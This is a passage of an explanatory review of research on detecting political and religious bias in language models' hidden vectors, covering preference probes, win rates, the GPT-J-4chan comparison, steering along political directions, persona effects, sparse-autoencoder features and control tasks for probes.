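| Actions | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| Emotions | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Numbers | 82.9% | 75.0% |

Most of the probe's gain over the association test comes from numbers. This is expected because the association test needs two fixed groups of words, and 6 is large compared with 1 but small compared with 10. Religions are more like emotions than numbers in this respect, and the two methods perform about equally well on emotions.

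The more relevant test is whether a probe works on kinds of words it wasn't trained on. Tang and colleagues trained on each set and tested on the other two, for example training on emotions and testing on numbers. The probe reached 93% accuracy, so it does transfer, and it did slightly better than the older association test, which reached 91%. But all of these tests had known right answers. There is no answer key for religions, so the 93% doesn't show how often the probe is right about them, or what being right would mean.

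### The win rate

To compare two religions, the researcher runs the probe on every pair of words with one from each religion. A religion's win rate is the share of pairs in which the probe ranks its word higher.

Suppose that two branches of Religion A score 1.4 and 0.3, and two branches of Religion B score 0.8 and 0.1. A's first branch scores higher than both of B's, and A's second branch scores higher than only B's second. A wins three of the four pairings, so its win rate is 75% and B's is 25%.

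Each win counts the same, whether the probe gives it a probability of 51% or 99%. A small but very consistent difference can therefore produce a high figure, as it can with the effect size of the association test.

The example simplifies by giving each word a fixed score. The model computes new hidden vectors for every prompt, and the second word's vector can depend on the first word, so the ranking of two words can change between prompts. In the published code's results from a short run on Mistral, with five happy and five unhappy training words, the probe ranks "democrat" above "libertarian" in one line and below it in another. Randomly swapping the positions prevents this from favouring one side overall, but it adds noise.

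For religion, Tang and colleagues compared ten branches each of Christianity, Islam and Judaism. Each religion's win rate is its average against the other two, averaged again over the three probes, so a model's three win rates should add up to 150%. In the published table the sums range from 144.0% to 150.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. A difference of two or three points between religions is therefore too small to rely on, and ten branches per religion may also be too few for statistically reliable results.

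### Results for politics and religion

The following averages cover all thirteen models and come from the individual results in the published table.

| Group | Compared with | Average win rate | Models above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing ideologies | Right-wing ideologies | 61.4% | 12 |
| Libertarian ideologies | Authoritarian ideologies | 62.8% | 13 |
| Christianity | Islam and Judaism | 53.7% | 9 |
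| Judaism | Christianity and Islam | 49.9% | 7 |
| Islam | Christianity and Judaism | 44.6% | 4 |
| Reformist religious branches | Traditional branches | 57.7% | 12 |
| Western countries | Eastern countries | 55.7% | 11 |
| European countries | African countries | 55.1% | 10 |

Politics shows the largest and most consistent asymmetries. The left's win rate is highest, at 73.2%, in the smallest LLaMA 2 model. The only model that favours the right had further training on posts from a far-right forum.

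These figures depend on the word lists. GPT-4 proposed the ideologies, and Tang and colleagues checked them by hand. A word like "fascism" without an equally disreputable counterpart would skew the win rate, just as it skews the association test. The comparison between libertarian and authoritarian ideologies is especially vulnerable to this because "authoritarian" is close to a criticism in ordinary English. According to the code's documentation, the manuscript is unpublished, and a submitted version would probably replace the datasets with ones better grounded in the literature.

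The results for religion are much less uniform. Christianity comes first in seven models and Judaism in six. Islam never comes first, and comes last in seven. The order can change completely within a family of models. In the 13-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA, Judaism wins 57.5% and Christianity 46.4%, while in the 34-billion-parameter version Judaism wins 35.4% and Christianity 62.8%. Almost the only general pattern is that Islam tends to do worse than the other two, and even that has exceptions, such as Mistral, where Judaism comes last.

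The paper's text gives higher averages, 62% for Christianity and 58% for Judaism. Each covers only the six models in which that religion was the clear winner, so they don't describe the typical model. The 45% for Islam covers all thirteen models.

Reformist branches beat traditional ones in every model but one. Tang and colleagues attribute both this and the low win rates for Islam to the dominance of English web text in the training data. English-language authors may well write more warmly about reform, but the result could also simply reflect the pleasant associations of words like "reform" and "progressive". Keeping such words out of the probe's training pairs doesn't rule this out, because a language model learns these associations from its own training text.

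The text contradicts the table in two places. It says all models but one prefer African countries to European ones, but the table shows ten of the thirteen preferring European countries. The abstract also describes Mistral as preferring Europe, so the text has probably swapped the two continents. The text also says all thirteen models favour Western over Eastern countries, but in the table GPT-J and the largest CodeLLaMA slightly favour Eastern countries.

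CodeLLaMA, which is LLaMA 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens of code, had the smallest asymmetries of any family. In the smallest version, the left's win rate is 52.4%, against 73.2% in the LLaMA 2 model of the same size. Tang and colleagues suggest that the code diluted the bias. Weaker probes could also explain the difference. In the middle-sized CodeLLaMA, the probe ordered only 73.4% of emotion pairs correctly, averaged over layers, against 96.6% in the matching LLaMA 2. A probe that makes more mistakes tends to produce win rates closer to 50%, whatever the model's associations are. Hai and Li (2026) note in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that a weak probe can mean either an unbiased model or a detector without enough power.

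Being "more positive" is also only one kind of favour. In eight of the thirteen models, the probe significantly preferred job titles with "female" in front of them to the same titles with "male". Tang and colleagues suggest that the emotion probe is picking up a stereotype of women as empathetic. A high win rate for a religion could likewise come from a stereotype of its members as gentle, even if the model doesn't associate them with competence or honesty.

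### The same model before and after training on 4chan

The most informative comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-J-4chan. EleutherAI, a research group, trained GPT-J on the Pile, a public collection of English text. GPT-J-4chan is the same model after further training on posts from the far-right politics board of the forum 4chan. The probes for both models used the same human labels and were about equally accurate on the harmless pairs, so a difference in probe quality can't explain a difference in the results.

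| Win rate | GPT-J | GPT-J-4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing ideologies | 71.3% | 44.7% |
| Libertarian ideologies | 63.3% | 68.1% |
| Christianity | 50.9% | 62.0% |
| Judaism | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| Islam | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Reformist branches | 64.2% | 54.2% |
| Western countries | 48.0% | 62.4% |

The left lost almost 27 points and fell behind the right. Most of the other changes are also what one would expect from the forum, with gains for Christianity and the West and losses for Judaism and reformist branches. This is good evidence that the probe responds to something real in the model, and that new text can change it substantially.

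Islam's win rate may have risen because Judaism's fell by 13.5 points, since a win rate measures each religion relative to the others. It seems unlikely that text from a far-right forum made the model associate Islam with better things, but the table doesn't show whether Islam's own associations became better, stayed the same or became worse by less than Judaism's. To find out, a researcher would have to compare Islam with neutral words in both versions of the model.

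The experiment shows that text can produce a political asymmetry in the vectors, but it changed the text at the end of training and used one model and one very unusual source. Finding out whether GPT-J's original 71.3% for the left came from the Pile would require measuring the Pile itself or training on different versions of it.

### What the comparison leaves open about post-training

Tang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, doesn't necessarily remove bias from hidden vectors. Their results support this in that the eleven post-trained models still show asymmetries. But the paper doesn't compare any of the eleven with its own base model, so we can't tell how post-training changed the asymmetry. Mistral, for example, gives the left 59.6% in the table. Post-training removed more than half of the asymmetry if the base version gave the left 75%, but created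 all of it if the base version gave the left 50%.

The closest test is a pair of WizardVicuna chat models, one of which is an "uncensored" variant without safety training. The variant favours the left slightly more, at 65.3% against 61.1%. It also favours Christianity more, at 58.2% against 50.5%, and Judaism less, at 44.8% against 52.8%. The average distance from 50% over all the comparisons is nearly the same in both models, at 8.6 points against 7.8. Leaving out the safety training therefore shifted individual preferences but didn't much change how lopsided the model was overall. Both models had the rest of their chat training, so comparing them provides no information about the effect of that training.

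Later studies with matched models suggest that post-training changes fairly little. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models and found that post-training largely preserved the internal patterns behind stereotypes about gender, race and profession. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model, through eight stages of post-training and found that the units linked to social bias stayed in nearly the same layers.

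### Later work on newer models

The thirteen models date from 2021 to 2023, and today's are far more capable. The closest later work, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), uses the open-weight models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. It concerns preferences between tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, so it doesn't show whether the newer models still favour the left or disfavour Islam. But its improvements to the method would carry over to a study of those biases.

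Gilg and colleagues had each model choose between two tasks at a time and carry out the one it chose. From these choices they calculated a score for every task, then trained a linear probe to predict that score from the hidden vector at the end of a prompt containing only that task. The vector therefore cannot contain traces of a competing task. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. On whole topics left out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

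They also checked whether the probe was only detecting the subject of the task. If a model prefers maths, a probe can predict its choices by recognising maths problems, without any information about the model's preferences. So they trained a second probe on vectors from a separate model that only encodes the content of texts. This probe predicted the choices less well. The same control would be useful for religion because it would show how much of a win rate any model of English text would produce.

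Changing the role that the model plays could reverse the probe's scores. With Gemma in its default role, the probe scored harmless tasks well above harmful ones. After a prompt gave the model an evil character, the same probe scored harmful tasks higher. The scores from the probe on the text encoder didn't reverse. Simpler instructions also shifted the Gemma probe's scores. For example, telling the model that it adores cheese raised the scores for tasks about cheese, and this closely tracked the change in the model's choices.

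A preference read from hidden vectors therefore describes the model in a particular context. Tang and colleagues always told their models not to be prejudiced, and nobody knows how much the win rates would change if the prompt left out that instruction, or if it described the model as a devout Muslim or a conservative senator. A careful study would report the win rates under several prompts.

Finally, Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects what the model does. In Gemma, they added the direction to the hidden vectors of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on whether they added or subtracted the direction for that task. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This didn't work on Qwen with the methods they tried, although the probe had predicted Qwen's choices even better than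 Gemma's.

An earlier report from the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, compares probes trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma-3-27B to predict the chat version's choices, a comparison that Tang and colleagues lacked. On topics left out of the training, the correlation was 0.82 with the chat model's vectors, 0.63 with the base model's and 0.35 with a simple text encoder. Much of the information that predicts the chat model's preferences is therefore already in the base model, and post-training adds to it, most of all for harmful requests, security, maths and coding.

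The newer evidence on religion comes from methods that don't use hidden vectors. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compares the words that people and models associate with different groups. It found that some religions had significantly more positive associations than others, both in humans and in Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku.

Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, took hostile sentences, such as one about a group controlling the world, and blanked out the group's name. They calculated how much the descriptive words in each sentence raise the probability the model gives to each group on a list. The model doesn't have to complete the sentence, so refusals don't affect the measurement. Jews were among the three groups with the strongest hostile associations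 in four of the five models tested. Newer versions were not reliably less biased. Llama 3 had the least bias of the five, but Gemma 2 associated both Jews and Muslims with hostile descriptions much more strongly than the first Gemma did.

This method can't easily separate prejudice from knowledge. A model whose training text includes a history of antisemitism will have learned which group the sentence about world control usually targets. The lists of groups also leave out Christians, so the results don't rank the three religions.

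Both studies tested versions of Mistral 7B and the smallest LLaMA 2, and their results agree only for Mistral. By Dutta and colleagues' measure, Mistral strongly associated Jews with hostile descriptions, and Judaism also came last with Tang and colleagues' probe. LLaMA 2 had considerable bias against Muslims by Dutta and colleagues' measure, but Islam's win rate with the probe was 52.7%, well ahead of Christianity's 37.1%.

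## Finding political and religious directions in hidden vectors

Tang and colleagues' preference probe compares two words at a time. To study longer texts, researchers look for a direction along which the hidden vectors of left-wing and right-wing texts differ. They can then measure where any text falls along that direction, or shift the hidden vectors along it while the model writes to see whether the output changes. A model can distinguish left-wing from right-wing texts in this way without favoring either side.

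### Three ways to find a direction

All the common methods start with texts from both sides and their hidden vectors at one layer.

- Difference of means: subtract the average vector of the right-wing texts from the average vector of the left-wing texts.
- Principal component: pair each left-wing text with a right-wing text on the same topic, subtract one vector from the other, and find the line along which these differences vary most.
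- Linear probe: use the weights of a probe trained to tell the two sides apart.

The researcher then scores a text as a linear probe does, using the direction's numbers as the weights.

In an invented example, each hidden vector has two numbers, and there is one statement from each side on three topics.

| Topic | Left-wing statement | Right-wing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
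| Guns | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Schools | (5, 4) | (4, 4) |

The left-wing average is (3, 2) and the right-wing average is (2, 2), so the difference of means is (1, 0). Along this direction, the left-wing statements score 1, 3 and 5, and the right-wing ones score 0, 2 and 4. The scores overlap because the topic changes the first number more than the politics does. A linear probe can learn the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and cancels the topic's effect. Every left-wing statement then scores 1 and every right-wing one scores 0.

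Researchers often report how well scores separate two groups as the area under the curve (AUC). Here, this is the share of all pairs of one left-wing and one right-wing text in which the left-wing text scores higher, with ties counting as half. In the example, the difference of means orders six of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.67, and the probe orders all nine correctly, for an AUC of 1. Random scores would give about 0.5.

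The probe separates these left-wing and right-wing statements better, but the difference of means works better for changing the vector of one into that of the other. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), to the vector of the right-wing statement on taxes gives (1, 0), which is the vector of the left-wing statement on taxes. The same works for guns and schools. Adding the probe's direction instead gives (1, −1), which doesn't resemble the vector of any of the six statements.

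*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The task was to sort left-wing from right-wing statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 1B | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 92.3% | 89.5% | 64.4% | 81.8% |
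| Principal component | 84.3% | 54.4% | 50.3% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe | 96.5% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 94.5% |

The principal component does worst because it doesn't use the labels. If the paired statements differ more in tone or length than in politics, it will capture tone or length instead. All the figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best.

### How steering tests a direction

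A probe may find information that the model never uses, as Belinkov pointed out. Steering tests this by changing the hidden vector h at some layer and letting the later layers continue from there. With a direction of length 1, the two usual changes are:

steered vector = h + α × direction

vector with the direction removed = h − (score of h) × direction

The number α sets how strong the push is and which way it goes. If pushing to the right makes the model write more conservative text, the direction has some influence on the output. A large enough push in any direction will change the output somehow, so careful researchers also test random directions of the same length, as Gilg and colleagues did.

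The steering strength, α, needs tuning because too high a value makes the output incoherent. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, its answer described both sides. Steering to the left produced an answer that questioned the idea, and steering to the right with α = 2 produced enthusiastic support for inheritance. At α = 2.5, the output was a string of fragments such as "support strongly believe that think".

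Steering can also work inside the model without showing in the answer. Hu and colleagues gave Mistral a statement in favour of taxing the rich and asked whether its social impact was positive or negative. When they steered the model to the right, the middle layers favoured "negative" as the next word, but the last two layers replaced it with "subject", probably the start of "subjective". An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no effect inside the model.

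### Lawmakers and news outlets

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a liberal–conservative direction in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress). They then trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. The score runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

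Kim and colleagues probed attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they needed 1,024 probes, one per head. They trained the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

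| Model | Best single head | Average of the 32 best heads | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Shuffling the scores among the politicians reduced the correlation to about 0.15, so the probes weren't just fitting noise. More flexible, non-linear probes did about equally well, which supports the idea that ideology lies along a line.

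Party alone accounts for much of these correlations. In a Congress split evenly between two parties whose scores don't overlap, a probe could rank every Republican to the right of every Democrat, order the members of each party at random, and still reach 0.75. The probes do seem to capture some differences within the parties, but much less than 0.87 might suggest.

Another possible objection is that the models had memorised the scores, since the prompts contained little more than a name. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels judge how far outlets lean left or right. The correlations, in the last column of the table, were only a little lower. News outlets have no voting records, so the probes must have found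 something more general than memorised scores.

In another test, Mistral wrote essays on immigration and abortion while a probe scored each token. The score moved to the liberal side when Mistral argued for immigration and to the conservative side when it argued against it. The probe was evidently scoring the argument Mistral was making at that point, so we can't infer which position the model favours from a liberal score on one sentence.

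Kim and colleagues had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues while steering them in the liberal or conservative direction at different strengths. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each essay was. Its ratings of a sample had already closely matched those of ten human raters, who included Democrats, Republicans and people from neither party. The correlation between the direction and strength of steering and the essay's rating was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion. Without steering, all three models wrote essays somewhat to the liberal side of the midpoint.

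Steering worked in the early-to-middle layers and had almost no effect in the later ones, although Vicuna's most predictive attention head is in layer 24 of 32. The layer where a probe predicts politics most accurately may therefore be a poor place to steer the model.

### Party in congressional tweets

Voting scores don't show how politicians talk, so *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam first showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party. The model was right 64.4% of the time.

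Tam then trained a probe at each layer on the hidden vectors of the tweets' last tokens. Each probe's AUC is the chance that a random Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a random Democratic one.

| Layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 and later | 0.92–0.945 |

Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the direction is stable there and enough later layers remain to process the changed vector. Scoring the tweets along the probe's direction at that layer gives an AUC of 0.945. Testing on tweets left out of training gives a more conservative estimate of 0.935. The difference-of-means direction gives an AUC of only 0.715.

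Party may take up more than one dimension in the model, as Tam concludes, but this gap doesn't show it. In the invented example above, a single direction separated the statements perfectly, yet the difference of means reached only 0.67 because the statements also varied in topic. Tweets vary in topic at least as much as those statements.

The 64.4% and the 0.945 aren't on the same scale, since the first is the share of correct answers and the second is the share of correctly ordered pairs. Tam adds that many tweets contain no hint of party, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", but the probe was given the same tweets. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up study, reports the average and spread of each party's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff midway between the averages would classify roughly 84% of tweets correctly. So the model seems to hold much more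 information about party than it uses when asked.

Part of the probe's advantage may come from its training on a very large number of labelled tweets, though. Tam also doesn't mention keeping all of a member's tweets in the same set, training or test, so the probe may partly recognise individual politicians by their habits, such as naming their home state.

### What changed when Tam steered the model

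Tam steered the model on 150 prompts about contested issues by pushing its hidden vector left or right by 15% to 30% of the vector's length. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for equitable coverage after a push to the left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. Steering also changed the responses to some prompts without obvious political content. The model's suggestions for good places to move to were Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

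The steered model also made up sources. It attributed a statement on Medicare for All to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, and one on the Supreme Court to Barack Obama. Tam couldn't find either statement. The invented sources usually matched the political side the model was steered toward, so the direction seems to carry information about people's affiliations as well as policies.

Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts shifted as expected, or what a random direction would have done. Of the five political prompts printed in full, two did not shift as expected. Steering to the right produced a warning about higher costs for sick people when the prompt was about repealing Obamacare, and a defence of adding justices to the Supreme Court. The follow-up reports that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Kim and colleagues' rated essays are therefore better evidence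 that political steering works on average, while Tam's examples show in more detail what steering changes.

### Why some lean survived removal

Tam also removed the direction instead of pushing along it. This worked well for "Bernie Sanders represents", which continued with a plain description of the senator's office and career. But "Medicare for All would" continued with "a step back for patient care", which is a conservative view, and "Repealing Obamacare would" still led to a warning of a public health crisis. Tam offers three possible explanations, and more than one may apply:

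- The model may lean left overall, because of its training text or the people who rated its answers. Such a lean could be spread throughout its weights, where removing one direction can't reach it.
- Party may occupy several directions, and the probe found only the main one.
- Later layers may rebuild the party information from other parts of the vector.

A general lean to the left can't explain the conservative line on Medicare. The other two explanations can be tested. After removing the direction, researchers could train a new probe on what remains. If it still predicts party, other directions also encode party. To test whether later layers rebuild the direction, researchers could remove it again at each of those layers and see whether the lean disappears.

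Even removing the direction completely wouldn't necessarily make the text neutral, because a score of zero isn't a neutral point. In the follow-up, Tam scored 84 prompts along the same direction, including one about how to cook a steak. The chat model's average score was 0.169, more "Republican" than the Republican tweets' average of 0.080, yet its answers were balanced. Scores along a direction are useful for comparing similar texts, but tweets and prompts are evidently too different to compare this way.

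The follow-up also compares the chat model with its base version. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the chat model's only from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model often took a side, sometimes left and sometimes right, where the chat model listed arguments for both. Tam interprets this to mean that post-training compressed the party signal without erasing it. But the direction came from the chat model, so Tam warns that the base model's scores along it may not measure party in the same way.

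### More than one kind of left and right

A single left-right direction mixes several disagreements. Hu and colleagues separated four: equality versus markets in economics, world versus nation in foreign affairs, liberty versus authority in civil matters, and progress versus tradition in society. They had GPT-4o write comments from each side on 970 news headlines, most of them American.

In early layers, the models only partly separated left from right. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the principal-component directions for economic equality, which counts as left, and for authority, which counts as right, had a cosine similarity of 0.85. By layer 28 it was −0.17. Anyone measuring a single axis in an early layer could easily mistake one direction for the other. The separate probes also generalized better than a single left-right probe to statements from other sources, a political quiz and a website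 about media bias.

But the directions partly reflect how GPT-4o portrays left and right, since it generated the training statements. The definitions are also debatable. They count liberty as left and authority as right, and they include gun policy among the civil topics, although American conservatives usually argue for liberty on guns. This may be one reason the linear probes were least accurate on civil topics in all eight models.

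### Steering in other languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested whether a direction learned from English text works in other languages. They used Llama 3.1 8B with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. They trained probes to find the 256 attention heads that best distinguished the two groups, and used the difference between the groups' mean activations in each head as the direction. To measure the effect, they used the model's position on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements to agree or disagree with.

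In English, steering moved the answers toward the intended side under all eleven wordings of the question. The English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This suggests that the political direction is at least partly shared across languages and doesn't consist only of English vocabulary.

The shifts outside English came with more unusable answers. In Turkish, the average number of unusable answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 after a medium-strength push toward liberal views. In Romanian, it rose from 2.9 to 25.6 after a push toward conservative views. The English average never exceeded 1.4. Because about half of the Turkish answers were missing, the measured change there could partly reflect which questions the model still answered.

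### Liberal and conservative personas

Steering assumes that a direction means the same thing in every context. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested this assumption by telling chat models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For each persona, they recorded hidden vectors for 9,493 common words and built 33 directions, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposite words. They then checked whether words on the liberal side also tended to lie on the good side.

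| Instruction to Llama 3.1 8B | Correlation | Side that goes with "good" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | Neither |
| Helpful AI assistant | 0.21 | Weak association |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 | Liberal |
| Conservative Republican | 0.79 | Conservative |

A one-sentence instruction was enough to create or reverse a strong association between politics and goodness. It also changed other associations, moving "hard" closer to "good" and "strong" under the conservative persona and "collective" closer to them under the liberal one. The changes were similar in all eight models tested, which had between 4 billion and 70 billion weights.

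These vectors come from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, where a persona has the most influence. When Kozlowski and colleagues averaged the vectors over the prompt's tokens instead, the differences between the personas followed the same pattern but were about half as large.

They also trained word2vec separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, using about 69 million tokens from each side. The differences between the two sets of word vectors correlated with the differences between the personas, at an average of 0.64 across the models. So a persona seems to bring out associations much like those in that side's own writing. The models plausibly learned both sets of associations from text, although the study didn't examine the models' training data.

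The correlation of 0.02 is surprising given that Tang and colleagues' probe favoured left-wing ideologies in twelve of thirteen models. Newer models may differ, and measuring where thousands of ordinary words fall is different from comparing ideologies. The low correlation also doesn't show that the model is neutral on issues. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements and then applied them to controversial ones. When the model was given no persona, these probes rated most liberal positions as true or acceptable, and the model's answers also tended to favour liberal positions.

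The same probes gave different readings when the persona changed. Under the conservative persona, they assigned the typical liberal claim well below a 50% probability of being true. The typical probability they assigned to conservative moral positions being acceptable ranged from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The probes stayed mostly accurate on uncontroversial statements, so a routine accuracy check wouldn't have revealed the problem.

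### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks hidden vectors into many smaller components, called features, without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + …

For any one text, nearly all the strengths f are zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

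Tam used this method on the congressional tweets, with a dictionary of 32,768 features of which at most 64 could be active at once. One feature responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly were all Republican. The top 30 for another feature, which responded to voting rights, were all Democratic. Of the ten features that mattered most for predicting party, five had a recognisable political theme, and one of the other five responded to heated language from both parties. At layer 18, the features predicted party with an AUC of 0.911, slightly below the 0.935 from the full vectors, so the dictionary loses some information.

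### Islam and violence-related features

Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, used existing sparse autoencoders to study religion in five models: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Gemma 2. They wrote short sentences, such as "This is a church", using 12 or 13 terms for each of five religions and 12 violent terms such as "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre". For each sentence they recorded the 20 most active features, then counted how many features each religion shared with the violent terms. Their Violence Association Index divides this count by the average for the five religions and multiplies by 100, so a score of 100 is average for that model.

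| Model | Islam | Christianity | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 117 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 122 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 110 | 94 | 106 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-2 small | 113 | 94 | 94 | 96 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Islam comes first in every model. The word lists are fairer than some earlier ones, because the Islamic terms are words like "mosque", "halal" and "Ramadan" and include no names of terrorists.

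The differences are small, however. In Llama, Islam's 109 represents 12 shared features and Christianity's 100 represents 11, a difference of one. Simbeck and Mahran do not report testing whether such gaps could arise by chance. The other religions often have identical counts, which suggests that many of the shared features have little to do with religion or violence. Some may respond to sentences that begin with "This is".

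One of the published counts for Gemma 2 9B also can't be what the paper describes, because Islam alone is listed as sharing 22 features with the violent terms, while the total number of different features for all the religions together is given as 18. Anyone relying on the index should recompute it from the published code and data.

Simbeck and Mahran's other measure gave less consistent results. They collected the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features and counted how many contained words such as "terrorism", "crime" or "attack".

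| Model | Islam | Christianity | Hinduism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.02% | 1.87% | 1.87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.98% | 2.77% | 2.68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 3.46% | 2.44% | 2.65% |
| GPT-2 small | 6.88% | 6.43% | 7.13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.23% | 2.52% | 4.44% |

Islam has the highest percentage in the three Gemma models, but Hinduism has the highest in GPT-2 and Llama. These percentages also depend on the texts the examples came from, which differ between the model families. A keyword search also treats a report of an attack on a mosque the same as a report of an attack by Muslims.

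The index shows a link between Islam and violence in all five models. This agrees with the earlier findings from word vectors and is some evidence that the link persists in hidden vectors. But Simbeck and Mahran didn't steer the models, so it isn't known whether the shared features affect what the models write about Muslims. A researcher could find out by suppressing those features while a model continues neutral sentences about each religion, and comparing the results with those from suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen features.

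## Checking what a measured preference shows

A single shared feature put Islam ahead of Christianity in Llama on Simbeck and Mahran's violence index. A quirk of the probe or a few unusual words can also produce a win rate of 58%, even across hundreds of comparisons, and even a reliable win rate may have nothing to do with favour. Most of the checks below reuse vectors the researcher has already recorded, so there is little reason to skip them.

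### Does the probe read the model or learn the task?

A probe with many weights can memorise its training examples, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed detecting this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Nothing about a word's meaning or grammar predicts its label, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

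Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict a word's part of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest learned random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo's vectors encode grammar.

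Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer. Choosing a layer for a preference probe by accuracy alone could likewise favor one where words are easier to identify over one that better represents the preference.

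In the review cited earlier, Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This matters for probes that predict a politician's party from a speech or tweet. For both words and sentences, researchers can instead compare the probe with one trained on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes can still recover a good deal from such a copy, even though it has learned nothing from text, so only the improvement over it counts as something the model learned.

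*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the control task was misleading. Its new probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The likely reason is that hidden vectors contain the word's identity, which a probe can use to predict the random labels, so its score on them doesn't depend only on what the probe itself learns. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

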